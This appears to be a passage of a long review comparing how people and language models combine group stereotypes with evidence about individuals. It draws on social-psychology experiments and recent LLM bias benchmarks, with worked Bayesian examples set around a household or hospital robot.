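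People's considered answers can also differ from their quicker associations. In *The base rate principle and the fairness principle*, Cao and Banaji (2016) introduced participants to Jonathan and Elizabeth, one of whom was a doctor and the other a nurse. When asked directly, participants judged the two equally likely to be the doctor, but a reaction-time test showed a stronger association between Jonathan and "doctor". Learning that Elizabeth was the doctor changed their direct answers but not the association. In *A Theory of Reliance on Individuating Information and Stereotypes in Implicit Judgments*, however, Rubinstein, Jussim and colleagues (2022) found that information about the individual reversed stereotyped judgments even on indirect tests. It remains unclear when these associations resist evidence.

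The broader finding that people usually give more weight to evidence about the individual than to group information is better supported. Kunda and Thagard's 1996 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, found this pattern overall. *In search of gender bias in evaluations and trait inferences* reports that reviews of experiments on gender agree that a person's gender has a small but significant effect on how others judge them. In that paper's own experiments, however, making the individual evidence less informative did not make people rely more on gender, although a simple weighing of the two would predict that it would.

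### How a label can change the evidence

Beliefs about a group can also change how people interpret evidence about an individual. In *A Hypothesis-Confirming Bias in Labeling Effects*, Darley and Gross (1983) showed 70 Princeton students a film of Hannah, a nine-year-old fourth grader. Some saw her playing in a bare, fenced schoolyard in a poor part of a city and read on a fact sheet that her father was a meat packer. Others saw her playing in a leafy park in a suburb of large houses and read that her father was an attorney.

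Half of each group rated her ability immediately. Their ratings were close to her actual grade whichever background they had seen, and differed significantly only in the liberal arts, one of three subject areas. The other half first watched her answer 25 test questions. The researchers had scripted an inconsistent performance in which she got some hard questions right and some easy ones wrong. These students all saw the same film of the test, but those who thought she was well off rated her higher in all three areas than those who thought she was poor.

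The students also remembered the test differently. Those who thought Hannah was well off estimated that she had answered 94% of the easy questions correctly, while those who thought she was poor estimated 79%. The first group also judged the test to be harder, at a late fourth-grade level instead of late third-grade, which excused her mistakes. Both groups believed they had based their opinions on the test.

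Darley and Gross concluded that people often treat a stereotype as a hypothesis and then test it in a way that favours it. Bayes' rule, as applied to Ruth, doesn't account for this error, because it treats a refusal as a refusal whatever the prior was. If a robot's human model classifies Ruth's wave as politeness because it assigns older people a high probability of wanting help, it may misclassify her second and third refusals too, and then more evidence won't correct the estimate.

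Students who had seen only Hannah's background rated her motivation, sociability and emotional maturity higher if she seemed well off. Her background affected ratings of her work habits and academic ability only among students who had also watched the film of the test.

This experiment is much weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Each of the four main groups had only 15 people. Baron, Albright and Malloy (1995) did not reproduce the pattern. They found that social class mattered mainly when participants had no performance to judge. Researchers have also failed to confirm a related result from Srull and Wyer (1979), in which people who first unscrambled sentences about hostile acts then saw more hostility in a stranger's ambiguous behaviour. A *Registered Replication Report* (2018) repeated that experiment in many laboratories and found no effect large enough to detect routinely. The replication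 primed people with unrelated sentences and gave them no belief about the stranger's group, so it doesn't refute Darley and Gross.

A better-supported example concerns the traits people infer without trying to. Mangels (2023) describes experiments in which participants read that either a professor or a garbage man had won a science quiz. They were less likely to infer that the garbage man was smart. A series of replications found similar results.

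### Two accounts of how people combine the two

Fiske and Neuberg's *A continuum of impression formation* (1990) describes how an observer forms an impression of a person in stages. The observer first places the person in a category, quickly and with little effort, and stops there if the person doesn't matter to them. Otherwise, the observer pays attention to further information and checks whether it fits the category. The observer keeps the category if the information fits and otherwise looks for a better one, perhaps a narrower one such as "retired athlete" in place of "old woman". The observer builds an impression from the person's characteristics one at a time only when no category fits.

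How far someone moves along this continuum depends on their motivation as well as the evidence. Neuberg and Fiske (1987) told participants that they would work with a man who had been hospitalised for schizophrenia. Participants paid more attention to information about him and relied less on the label when their chance of a prize depended on his performance as well as their own.

Kunda and Thagard rejected the idea that the category comes first. In their 1996 model, the stereotype, the person's traits and the person's behaviour all influence the impression at the same time. As Thagard and Kunda explain it, each concept is a unit in a network, with positive links between concepts that go together and negative links between concepts that conflict. For the insulted construction worker, the units would include "construction worker", "aggressive" and "did not react". Each unit starts with a small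 activation, such as 0.01, and the things the observer has actually seen receive a strong extra input. On every cycle, each unit j adds up the input from its neighbours,

net_j = Σ w_ij × a_i,

where a_i is the activation of a neighbouring unit i and w_ij is the strength of the link, which can be negative. A positive total raises the unit's activation and a negative total lowers it, usually within limits of −1 and 1. The cycles continue until the numbers stop changing. Concepts whose activation ends above a threshold, such as zero, become part of the impression.

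In the insult experiment, "did not react" suppresses "aggressive", so the two men get equal ratings for aggressiveness. But "construction worker" is also linked to "working class", which is linked to punching and cursing. Not reacting to an insult doesn't suppress "working class", so "construction worker" can still activate punching and cursing through it. Thagard and Kunda argue that Fiske and Neuberg's sequence doesn't explain why the kind of judgment should matter. The network also allows several stereotypes to act together, whereas in the sequence one dominates.

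Kunda and Thagard's program, IMP, reproduced the results of many earlier experiments. Its designers chose the links to represent what the participants already believed, so these matches are weaker evidence for the model than successful predictions of new results would be. The model also covers only fast, automatic impressions. It doesn't describe someone who notices a prejudice and tries to correct for it, and it barely covers motivation, which Fiske and Neuberg's account handles better.

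Both accounts allow the same evidence to lead to different judgments of people from different groups, and the difference doesn't always favour the group with the better reputation. Bettencourt, Manning and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining Extremity in Evaluation of Group Members*, combined 1,153 results from 201 studies to test three explanations:

- According to expectancy-violation theory, people react strongly to someone who defies a stereotype. In one experiment, White participants rated skilful Black job applicants above identical White ones, and rated unskilful White applicants below identical Black ones.
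- According to complexity-extremity theory, people have a simpler picture of groups they don't belong to, so each new fact about an outsider changes their opinion more.
- According to the theory of subjective group dynamics, people are hardest on members of their own group who let it down. Belgian students preferred likeable Belgians to likeable North Africans, but with unlikeable people it was the other way round.

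Bettencourt and colleagues found considerable support for each explanation under some conditions. A counterfactual test on a human model therefore needs both favourable and unfavourable evidence about the person. If the test used only favourable evidence, a model that had learned the expectancy-violation pattern might appear to favour a group that it treats worse in other cases.

### Character and situation

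Even without a stereotype, people tend to explain what someone does by that person's character and overlook the situation. Psychologists call this error the correspondence bias.

In Jones and Harris's *The Attribution of Attitudes* (1967), participants read an essay for or against Fidel Castro and estimated the writer's real attitude on a scale from 10 to 70, where higher numbers meant more support for Castro. When the writers had supposedly chosen their side, the average estimates were 59.6 for a favourable essay and 17.4 for an unfavourable one. When an instructor had supposedly assigned the side, the averages were 44.1 and 22.9. The gap was still about half as large in the second case, although an assigned side is very little evidence of what the writer believes.

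Ross named the tendency "the fundamental attribution error" in 1977. That year, he, Amabile and Steinmetz demonstrated it with a quiz. They randomly assigned people to be questioners or contestants, and the questioners wrote difficult questions about subjects they knew. Contestants and onlookers then rated the questioners as more knowledgeable than the contestants, even though they knew the questioners had picked the subjects.

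Researchers have reproduced the essay result many times. People in East Asian samples correct for the situation more readily when experimenters make it obvious. Ames, Fiske and Todorov (2011) conclude that people can take the situation into account when they make the effort, but usually predict others' behaviour from a fixed impression of their character.

A household robot could easily make this mistake. Suppose Ruth refuses help on the stairs because they are narrow and she doesn't want a machine beside her. If the robot records that she "prefers to do things herself", it won't offer help in the kitchen, where she might want it. Stereotypes can affect when people make this mistake. In the replications that Mangels cites, participants were more likely to explain behaviour by the situation when it contradicted a stereotype. An observer who credits a garbage man's quiz win to easy questions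 can go on believing the stereotype.

### Warmth and competence

Stereotypes differ in content as well as strength. Fiske, Cuddy, Glick and Xu (2002) asked Americans how society views a range of groups and found that two dimensions, warmth and competence, accounted for much of the difference between groups. Warmth is whether a group seems to mean well, and competence is whether it seems able to act on its intentions. Many groups scored high on one and low on the other. Participants said society sees older people as warm but not very competent, and rich people as competent but cold. Homeless people scored low on both.

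The researchers also proposed that people see a group as competent because it has high status, and as cold because it competes with their own group for resources. Studies in other countries have found similar patterns. The link between status and competence has held up well, but the link between competition and coldness is weaker.

A single score for how positively a model describes a group would miss this. A human model could always describe older people kindly and still predict that Ruth can't manage her own medicine.

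### Are stereotypes accurate?

If stereotypes were usually accurate, a robot with little evidence about an individual would have good reason to use them. The psychologist Lee Jussim has argued for decades that stereotypes are often accurate. In *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality* (2015), Jussim concludes that people's views of groups are at least moderately accurate, and that the biases in their judgments of individuals are real but on average weak and short-lived.

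Researchers measure the accuracy of stereotypes by asking people to estimate, for example, what share of engineers are women, and comparing the answers with census data or other statistics. *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, Jussim's reply to critics published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports more than 50 studies like this. In the science magazine Nautilus, he writes that nearly all the correlations between belief and reality exceed 0.5. Fewer than 5% of effects in social psychology are that large.

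A review of gender stereotypes had similar results. As reported in PsyPost's *Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude*, 85% of people's beliefs were right about whether men or women scored higher on a trait, and the average correlation between shared beliefs and actual differences was 0.77. People underestimated differences in cognitive abilities, occupations and academic performance, but overestimated differences in personality, behaviour and social attitudes, which are closer to what a household robot would need to predict.

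A high correlation doesn't rule out exaggeration. Suppose two groups differ by 2, 4 and 6 points on three traits, and someone believes the differences are 4, 8 and 12. The correlation is a perfect 1, although every believed difference is twice the real one. Averaging many people's answers cancels out individual errors, so one person's beliefs are usually less accurate than the average.

Bian and Cimpian object that these studies measure the wrong kind of belief. Most stereotypes, they argue, are general statements such as "boys are good at maths", which specify no percentage. People accept such statements on loose grounds. For example, "ducks lay eggs" sounds true, although males and ducklings don't lay any. If they are right, good estimates of percentages are no evidence that stereotypes are accurate. Even if stereotypes are the estimates themselves, they may have little to do with everyday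 judgments, because people reason more readily with general statements.

In Nautilus' *Why Did a Major Paper Ignore Evidence About Gender Stereotypes*, Jussim attacks a review by the psychologist Naomi Ellemers. Ellemers accepts that stereotypes partly reflect real differences between men and women, but she is concerned that stereotypes also affect how people see themselves and how others treat them. A stereotype could then be accurate today partly because people have acted on it.

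Jussim and his colleagues say in *Unasked Questions* (2018) that they don't claim every stereotype is accurate, and Jussim co-wrote a 2013 paper on the inaccuracy of stereotypes about national character. There is strong numerical evidence that people often know which of two groups scores higher and roughly where the larger differences lie. Bian and Cimpian's objection is still serious, because few of these studies test whether people use the same numbers when they judge an individual. Accuracy about a group also doesn't guarantee a correct prediction for one member of it. If the base rate for accepting help is 0.4, a robot that assumed every woman of Ruth's age refuses it would be wrong about 40 in 100 of them.

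### When the judge is a language model

Some of what affects human judgment has no direct equivalent in a language model. Mood changes how people use evidence. Across four experiments with 419 students, *Mood and the impact of category membership and individuating information* found that sad participants were influenced by evidence about the individual. Bodenhausen (1990) found that people stereotyped more at the time of day when they were least alert. A language model doesn't get tired, and it can't win a prize for understanding its partner, the incentive that worked on Neuberg and Fiske's participants. An instruction to be accurate may still change its output, but only as more text in the prompt.

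A model also belongs to no human group. Two of the explanations that Bettencourt and colleagues tested depend on whether the observer and the other person share a group, so they don't apply directly to a model. It could still reproduce the patterns, because it learned from text by people who do belong to groups. A prompt can also give it a kind of membership. The Association for Psychological Science's *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs* describes a study in which Banaji, a psychologist, and her colleagues asked models to pair the names of AI systems with pleasant or unpleasant words. The models favoured themselves only when the prompt told them which model they were. When the researchers gave a model a false identity, it favoured that identity.

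People can also decline to judge. Students who had seen only Hannah's background ticked "insufficient information" for 43% of the traits on their form, compared with 22% for those who had seen her take the test. In Zhang and Soh's method, the program reads off probabilities for a fixed list of answers, so unless the designer includes "can't tell" in the list, the robot gets a prediction no matter how little information the prompt contains.

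The dispute over accuracy doesn't carry over to language models either. The accuracy studies asked people for numbers, whereas a model learns largely from what people write, much of it stories and general statements. Retelling can make these more stereotyped. In *Many mickles make a muckle*, Dallimore and colleagues had people memorise descriptions of men and women and pass them on from one person to the next. The descriptions drifted towards gender stereotypes after passing through only four people's memories. Training text contains a lot of retold material, so a model's prior could be more exaggerated than the percentages people give researchers.

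Models also give more uniform and more extreme answers than people do, according to Banaji's description of her group's studies in Social Science Space's interview *Mahzarin Banaji on Social Cognition* (2026). As an illustration, she suggests that where 60% of people find one face more competent than another, a model might choose that face 90% of the time. She adds that newer models seem no less biased than older ones, though she wants further tests. If ten human carers visited Ruth, probably only some of them would underestimate her, but ten robots running the same model would be likely to all make the same mistake.

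## How the model weighs the group against the individual

A robot's prediction about someone can be wrong because its language model started from a bad prior, or because the model gave too little weight to evidence about the individual. Either error can produce the same wrong prediction, but the two need different tests.

### An example in odds

Suppose a delivery robot in a hospital corridor estimates whether the person ahead is about to step into its path. In group A, 12% of people do this, and in group B, 10% do. The robot's language model has the right prior for group B, but its prior for group A is 30%. The person then glances at the robot. People who will stay out of the way are five times as likely to glance at it as people who will step into its path.

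The formula is the same as for the engineers and lawyers, O = Q × R. Q is the odds before the glance that the person will step out, R is 1/5, and O is the odds after the glance. The probability of stepping out is then O / (1 + O).

| | Prior | Odds before the glance | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B | 10% | 0.111 | 0.022 | 2.2% |
| Group A, starting from the base rate | 12% | 0.136 | 0.027 | 2.7% |
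| Group A, starting from the model's prior | 30% | 0.429 | 0.086 | 7.9% |

After the glance, the robot estimates that a person from group A is 5.7 percentage points more likely to step out than a person from group B. About half a point of that gap comes from the real difference between the groups, and the rest from the inflated prior.

The model's odds for group A were 3.1 times too high before the glance and remain so after it, because the evidence multiplies the correct odds and the model's odds by the same factor. More evidence would shrink the error in percentage points, as Ruth's second refusal did. Whether the remaining error matters depends on the threshold at which the planner acts.

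A model with accurate priors might still give the glance only half its proper weight, which in odds means replacing R with its square root, about 0.45. It would then put group A at 5.7% and group B at 4.7%. These estimates are too high for both groups but similar to each other, so a counterfactual test that changes only the group label would reveal little of the error. To catch it, a tester has to change the evidence and check whether the prediction changes enough. A model with both faults would put group A at 16.1%, so underweighting evidence also increases the error that a bad prior causes.

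### Where an inflated prior could come from

Writers tend to record what is unusual. A pedestrian who walks into a delivery robot may end up in a news story, while nobody writes about the hundreds who step aside. For this alone to turn 12% into 30%, writers would have to be about three times as likely to mention a person in group A who steps out as one who doesn't. If they were equally selective about group B, the model's prior for that group would rise to 26%, and the two groups would still look similar. Selective writing creates a large gap only if writers are more selective about one group, as when a report of a car crash gives the driver's age only if the driver is old. This mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect in real training data is unknown.

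*Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality* (2023) raises the possibility that a model may describe Americans and South Koreans correctly just by repeating stereotypes that happen to be accurate. The study suggests checking whether models do better where stereotypes are more accurate. If they are repeating stereotypes, they should, for example, do better on gender differences in personality than on national character.

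Exaggeration of real differences is easier to measure. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, use a formula from Bordalo, Coffman, Gennaioli and Shleifer's *Stereotypes* (2016):

believed average for A = (1 + γ) × actual average for A − γ × actual average for B.

The parameter γ (gamma) measures how much the belief exaggerates the difference between the groups. When γ is 0, the belief is accurate. When γ is 1, the 12% in the corridor example becomes 2 × 12% − 10% = 14%, and group B's 10% becomes 2 × 10% − 12% = 8%. A real difference of 2 percentage points therefore becomes a believed difference of 6.

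The formula reflects the idea that people overestimate how common a group's distinctive traits are, even when those traits are rare in the group. About 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, compared with less than 2% of the world's population. With γ at 1, someone would believe that about 18% of people of Irish descent have it.

Jeoung and colleagues estimated γ for six language models using the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey. Participants place themselves on scales, such as one from government health insurance (1) to private insurance (7), and say where they think each party stands. The researchers asked the models where the parties stand and compared the answers with the average positions of participants who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Across ten questions, the average γ ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, compared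 with 0.44 for the human participants.

On average, every model exaggerated the differences between the parties, and by more than people did. But the models' results varied a lot, with standard deviations between 0.71 and 2.19. On a second questionnaire, about moral values, γ was lower for five of the six models, and Llama 3 8B's was −0.33, so it understated the differences between the parties.

The question asks about the party, which can take a more extreme position than its average supporter, so even an accurate answer could produce a positive γ. But people answered the same question, so the gap between them and the models is better evidence of exaggeration than the models' figures alone.

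Even the highest γ that Jeoung and colleagues measured on the election survey would raise the 12% to only 15.3%. Reaching 30% would take a γ of 9. Because the formula multiplies a real difference, a difference of 2 points produces little exaggeration, and a prior of 30% would need some other cause as well.

Later training on people's ratings of a model's answers can also change a prior. In Hofmann and colleagues' study, it did so for the named group but not for the dialect. This training could also overcorrect. If raters mark down any answer that distinguishes between groups, a model may learn to give 10% for both groups in the corridor, which is slightly too low for group A. Jeoung and colleagues call for research on how this training affects exaggeration.

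Some errors about groups may come more from whose writing the model learned from than from exaggeration. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports on a study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of non-Western ones, possibly because Western writers produced more of the training text.

### Whether models use evidence about the individual

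Language models can also make the opposite mistake and neglect the base rate, as Kahneman and Tversky's participants did. *CBEval* (2024) gave models a few puzzles of this kind, one adapted from a well-known human example, and most of the leading models of the time got them wrong. GPT-4o answered correctly and identified the puzzle as a test of base-rate neglect, while the smaller GPT-4o mini answered incorrectly. Recognising a famous puzzle is weak evidence that a model would solve the same problem in a kitchen, where nothing marks it as a test.

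Language models seem to capture much of how one fact about a person relates to another. Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, found that GPT-4o could reproduce the correlations between people's attitudes on diverse topics. In principle, it can therefore use something a person has said to predict their opinion on something else.

It is less clear whether models use this ability when they also know the person's group. Some researchers build "digital twins", language models that receive a real person's data and answer questions in that person's place. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins given rich information about an individual with twins given only demographic information. The extra information made predictions about the individual only slightly more accurate, and the fully informed twins still answered more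 like the demographics-only twins than like the real people.

The fully informed twins resembled the demographics-only twins more than they resembled twins with no personal information. The demographic information itself therefore seems to have mattered, although two sets of answers from one model might resemble each other to some degree whatever information it received. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) likewise concludes that richer descriptions do not make models faithful stand-ins for individuals. It remains possible that the extra facts had little bearing on the questions, in which case no method could have gained much from them.

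### Preferences that go against the stereotype

In *PERSONAMEM-V2*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tried to ensure that the individual evidence was relevant. They used GPT-5 to create 1,000 fictional users with more than 20,000 preferences in total, along with their conversations with a chatbot. The users rarely state a preference directly. For example, a user might ask the chatbot to polish an email that happens to reveal what he likes to eat. Each preference appears in a conversation of two to six turns, and the researchers joined these conversations into histories of up to 32,000 tokens. A longer version, with 128,000 tokens, also contains unrelated conversations about programming and mathematics.

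At the end of the history, the user asks a question. In the multiple-choice version, the model chooses from four reasonable answers, only one of which suits this user. The researchers also ran an open-ended version, in which other language models graded the answers.

Some preferences were stereotypical for the user, some went against the stereotype, and some were neutral. To check the labels, the researchers showed GPT-5 a preference on its own and had it guess what kind of person would hold it. A preference counted as stereotypical only if the guess was close to the actual user, and as anti-stereotypical only if the guess conflicted with the user. "Stereotypical" therefore means what GPT-5 associates with a kind of person, which may differ from what is common among real people.

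Accuracy averaged 48.9% (±5.7) for stereotypical preferences, 41.6% (±3.3) for neutral ones and 33.0% (±5.0) for anti-stereotypical ones across six OpenAI models and both lengths of history. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on what is typical of a population instead of on the individual's behaviour.

Even perfect reasoning would produce some gap of this kind, because when the evidence leaves room for doubt, a prior makes predictions more accurate for typical people and less accurate for unusual ones. A robot that used the true base rates in the hospital corridor would also make most of its mistakes about the people who do the less likely thing. The gap shows that the models used a prior, which is not a fault in itself.

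The result is more worrying because of how the questions were filtered. The researchers discarded any question that a model could answer without the history, and any question where a wrong option also matched the user's preference. Only about 30% of the questions passed all the checks. The history should therefore have contained enough to settle each answer, and the prior should hardly have mattered. Yet on the multiple-choice version, accuracy on anti-stereotypical preferences was only 8 points above the 25% expected from guessing.

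However, GPT-5 both wrote and checked the conversations, and it may have left weaker hints about preferences that didn't fit the user. Giving the same conversations to human readers would show whether the three kinds of preference were equally easy to find. The users are also invented, so there is no real population to supply a base rate. The experiment can therefore show that models rely too heavily on a prior, but not that the prior is inflated.

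Shortening the history from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens made no significant difference to accuracy. Removing irrelevant material would have helped if the models' main difficulty had been finding the hints, so it was interpreting them. The models did somewhat worse when a preference had changed over time (35.4%, against 40.1% for stable ones), although the margin of error there was more than 10 points. They did worst, at 17.5% (±11.7), when they had to distinguish someone else's preferences from the user's. A robot in a shared home could often face this problem. If Ruth's daughter dictates a shopping list in the kitchen, the robot may start serving Ruth her daughter's favourite yoghurt.

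Jiang and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on similar questions about other fictional users. It scored 53.8% on the multiple-choice version, compared with 45.6% for GPT-5-Chat. A version that wrote and kept a 2,000-token summary of each user, instead of rereading the whole history, scored 55.2%. So the conversations contained usable evidence that the larger models had missed. These overall scores don't show whether training narrowed the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical preferences, because a model can improve by the same amount on both.

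### Profiles and the group average

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, used real people's answers. They took 1,000 participants in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, and selected 55 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as the importance of friends, confidence in elections and the merits of competition. Seven language models answered the questions under three conditions:

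- With no information about the person, which shows the model's default answers.
- With a profile giving the person's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status.
- With a conversation of up to five turns in place of the profile, in which the person asked a chatbot for career or investment advice.

They measured fit by correlating a model's 55 answers with the real person's 55 answers and averaging over all 1,000 people. To find out what the models were doing to individuals, they also calculated a homogenisation rate, which is the share of people for whom

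d(model's answers, group average) < d(person's own answers, group average),

where d is the distance between two sets of answers. They calculated it separately for groups defined by age, education and so on, and then averaged the results. If the rate is 80%, the model's version of a person is more typical of the group than the real person is in 80% of cases. As a baseline, they replaced the model's answers with those of another real person drawn at random from the same group, and the rate was about 50%.

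| Model | Fit, no information | Fit, profile | Fit, conversation | Homogenisation, profile | Homogenisation, conversation | Size of group differences, profile (people = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.599 | 83.2% | 71.7% | 1.46 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.557 | 80.8% | 32.4% | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% | 1.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.585 | 69.4% | 46.7% | 1.40 |
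| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.581 | 66.9% | 52.4% | 1.77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.540 | 55.3% | 43.8% | 1.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.493 | 28.0% | 19.5% | 0.52 |

(The figures for conversations average the two topics.)

For five models, a profile improved the fit but also pulled the answers towards the averages of the person's own groups. To test this, the researchers shuffled the group labels among the participants 10,000 times and recalculated the homogenisation rate each time. The five models' real rates were higher than chance would explain on all six attributes. In both the Llama and Qwen families, the larger model homogenised more than the smaller one. Replacing the profile with a conversation lowered the rate for all seven models.

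Zhong and colleagues conclude that profiles improve the average fit by replacing individuals with group stereotypes, and that conversation partly reverses this. Their measurements only partly support the first claim and give little support to the second.

### When the group average is the right answer

Suppose that a model knows nothing about a person except their group, and has to give one number, c, as its guess at their answer. If the group's answers have mean μ and variance σ², the expected squared error is

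σ² + (μ − c)².

This is smallest when c equals μ, so the group average is the best possible guess. Guessing the answer of another group member, chosen at random, gives an expected squared error of 2σ², which is twice as large. (Zhong and colleagues use the median as the group average, which is the best guess when a mistake counts in proportion to its size. The argument is otherwise the same.)

The homogenisation rate penalises a model for predicting the group average, even though this is more accurate than copying a random group member. A model that always gave the average would score about 100%, while one that copied a random member would match the 50% baseline despite having twice the squared error. A model that reproduced each person's answers exactly would score 0%, but so would one that gave wildly extreme answers to every question. A model that uses a profile well should have a high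 rate, and a low rate may mean that the predictions are excellent or terrible. The test with shuffled labels doesn't help here, because a model that used accurate group averages would pass it too.

The models' answers varied less than people's, which is not a bad sign. If a profile accounts for 10% of the variation in people's answers, for example, the best predictions from that profile should have a standard deviation about a third as large as that of the real answers. Under the profile condition, the models' standard deviations within groups were between 0.49 and 1.04 times those of people.

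Predicting larger differences between groups than really exist would be better evidence of a mistake. Five of the seven models did this when given a profile, although Llama 3.1 70B only barely. If both groups follow the exaggeration formula, the predicted difference is 1 + 2γ times the real one, so QwQ-32B's figure of 1.77 corresponds to a γ of about 0.39. That is lower than any model's average in Jeoung and colleagues' test on party politics. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, though, because Jeoung and colleagues asked about groups directly, while Zhong and colleagues averaged predictions about individuals.

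Compression would also be a mistake if it lowered accuracy. When given a profile, Qwen2.5-7B moved 69.4% of people closer to their group's average, and its fit was worse than with no information. It also exaggerated group differences by 40%, which makes it the clearest case of harmful stereotyping in the study. GPT-5.1 had the second-highest homogenisation rate, but its fit improved with a profile and it slightly understated the differences between groups. On these measures, it could have been making sensible use of the little information it had.

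A model could improve its fit without learning anything about what distinguishes one person from another, because much of the correlation comes from knowing how people in general answer each question. When Qwen2.5-7B gave everyone the same answers, its correlation was 0.599, only slightly below the best score any model achieved with a profile.

A robot's most serious mistake would be to neglect the evidence it has about an individual. The conversations do not test for this, because GPT-5 wrote the user's side from the same demographic profiles. For example, a 57-year-old clerk in Serbia asks which short course would raise his pay fastest. The real clerk never said this, and nothing in the conversation comes from his survey answers, so a model that moves away from the group average after reading it is responding to invented details.

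The fit scores are consistent with that. For GPT-5.1, a conversation lowered the homogenisation rate from 80.8% to 32.4%, but it also lowered the fit from 0.613 to 0.557, below the score with no information. Three other models also fit worse with a conversation than with no information. Their answers had moved away from the average without getting closer to the person. Confused answers lower the homogenisation rate as effectively as insightful ones do. In the Serbian clerk's case, Llama 3.1 8B read the conversation about investment and then answered a question about confidence in elections. It chose "a great deal" but explained that it would choose "none at all".

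The instructions also differed. The model was told to tailor its response to the user when given a profile, but to adopt the user's perspective and answer as that person when given a conversation. Some of the difference in results may come from this change of wording.

Zhong and colleagues shortened the career conversations for 200 people. GPT-5.1's homogenisation rate stayed above 80% after one turn and after three, then fell to 23.6% after five. DeepSeek-V3's fell gradually, from 78.7% with a profile to 36.6% after five turns, and Qwen2.5-72B's hardly fell. A robot's designer can't assume that the same amount of conversation will affect every model equally.

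They also used 80 conversations between real people and chatbots, taken from a public collection called PRISM. Three of the four models gave answers further from the group averages after a real conversation than after a profile. Using real conversations removes the problem of invented users, but the test still measures only distance from the average, so it doesn't show that the models understood these people better.

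In one small experiment, the researchers gave GPT-5.1 real evidence about the individual by adding statements to the profile based on the person's survey answers, such as that the person strongly values family. The homogenisation rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the statements worked as further clues to the person's group, which would mean that the model failed to use them as evidence about the individual. But the rate alone doesn't show whether the predictions became less accurate. Comparing the predictions with the person's answers to questions that the statements didn't cover would show this.

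Zhong and colleagues advise designers to build a history of a person's interactions instead of relying on demographic labels. This may well be good advice, since a real history contains evidence that a label doesn't, but their experiment doesn't establish that using a history makes predictions more accurate.

The defence of the group average is also limited to cases where a model has to give a single number, and a robot often doesn't need one. If half of a group want a robot to keep 1 metre away and the other half want 3 metres, the average of 2 metres suits nobody. If the planner receives the whole distribution, the robot can ask people what they prefer, or start at 3 metres and come closer if invited. A distribution that is too narrow would be a mistake even if its centre were right, and Zhang and Soh found that text-davinci-003's predictions were narrower than people's judgments.

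### Explaining behaviour by character or situation

A model has to interpret evidence about an individual before it can weigh that evidence. A few researchers have tested whether language models share people's tendency to explain behaviour by character and overlook the situation.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including the fundamental attribution error. In each test, a model answered two questions about a management decision that differed only in the feature meant to trigger the bias. The usual score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, so answers of 5 and 4 on a seven-point scale give 0.2. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 is the maximum.

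GPT-4o, now an old model, showed a fairly small fundamental attribution error. It scored 0.18, compared with 0.60 for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number mentioned earlier. It scored only 0.06 for stereotyping, but GPT-4o itself had written the stereotypes for the test, and many were mild.

Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, examined whether a person's group changes the explanation. They described successes and failures in ten areas of life, such as someone winning a national mathematics competition, and varied the person's name and stated identity. A model then had to explain the outcome by effort, ability, the difficulty of the task or luck. The researchers calculated

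d = (p_effort + p_ability) − (p_difficulty + p_luck),

where each p is the probability the model gave to that explanation. A positive d means that the model credits or blames the person more than the situation.

Aya Expanse 8B mostly attributed outcomes to difficulty and luck, while Qwen 32B and Llama 3.3 70B most often attributed them to effort. All three attributed failures more to the person when the prompt included a second person with the same outcome. A robot in a shared home could therefore explain the same mistake differently depending on who else is in the room.

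Raj and colleagues say in summary that the models give marginalised groups less credit for success and more blame for failure, but their detailed results are more mixed. The models often attributed the failures of French, German and Japanese people to the people themselves, and they gave Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women more internal explanations than men from the same groups. These differences show that identity affects the explanation, but not which explanation is wrong, because the prompts give almost no information about the circumstances and, as Raj and colleagues acknowledge, there is no correct answer to compare with.

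The role a prompt gives a model can also change whom or what the model blames. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, wrote 200 accounts of tasks that had gone wrong for ambiguous reasons. Each model judged every account twice, once as the AI agent that had done the task and once as an outside reviewer. When two AI agents had worked together, the models changed their verdict in 26% to 39% of cases. Most often, they blamed circumstances when judging as the agent and blamed the agent when judging as the reviewer. People show a similar asymmetry when explaining their own failures and other people's.

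In the accounts where an agent had worked for a human user, GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in both roles in 94% of cases, even though the user's instructions could also have been at fault. It changed its verdict in the other 6%. The experiment concerns failures by AI agents, so it provides little evidence about how models explain human behaviour. But it suggests that a robot using GPT-5.1 might be more likely to blame itself than to blame Ruth when a vague request goes wrong.

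A model may also judge behaviour better when the prompt describes the circumstances. *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* (2026) added information about a user's goal and the context of a message to prompts for classifying social media posts. With this information, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma performed better and showed less attribution bias.

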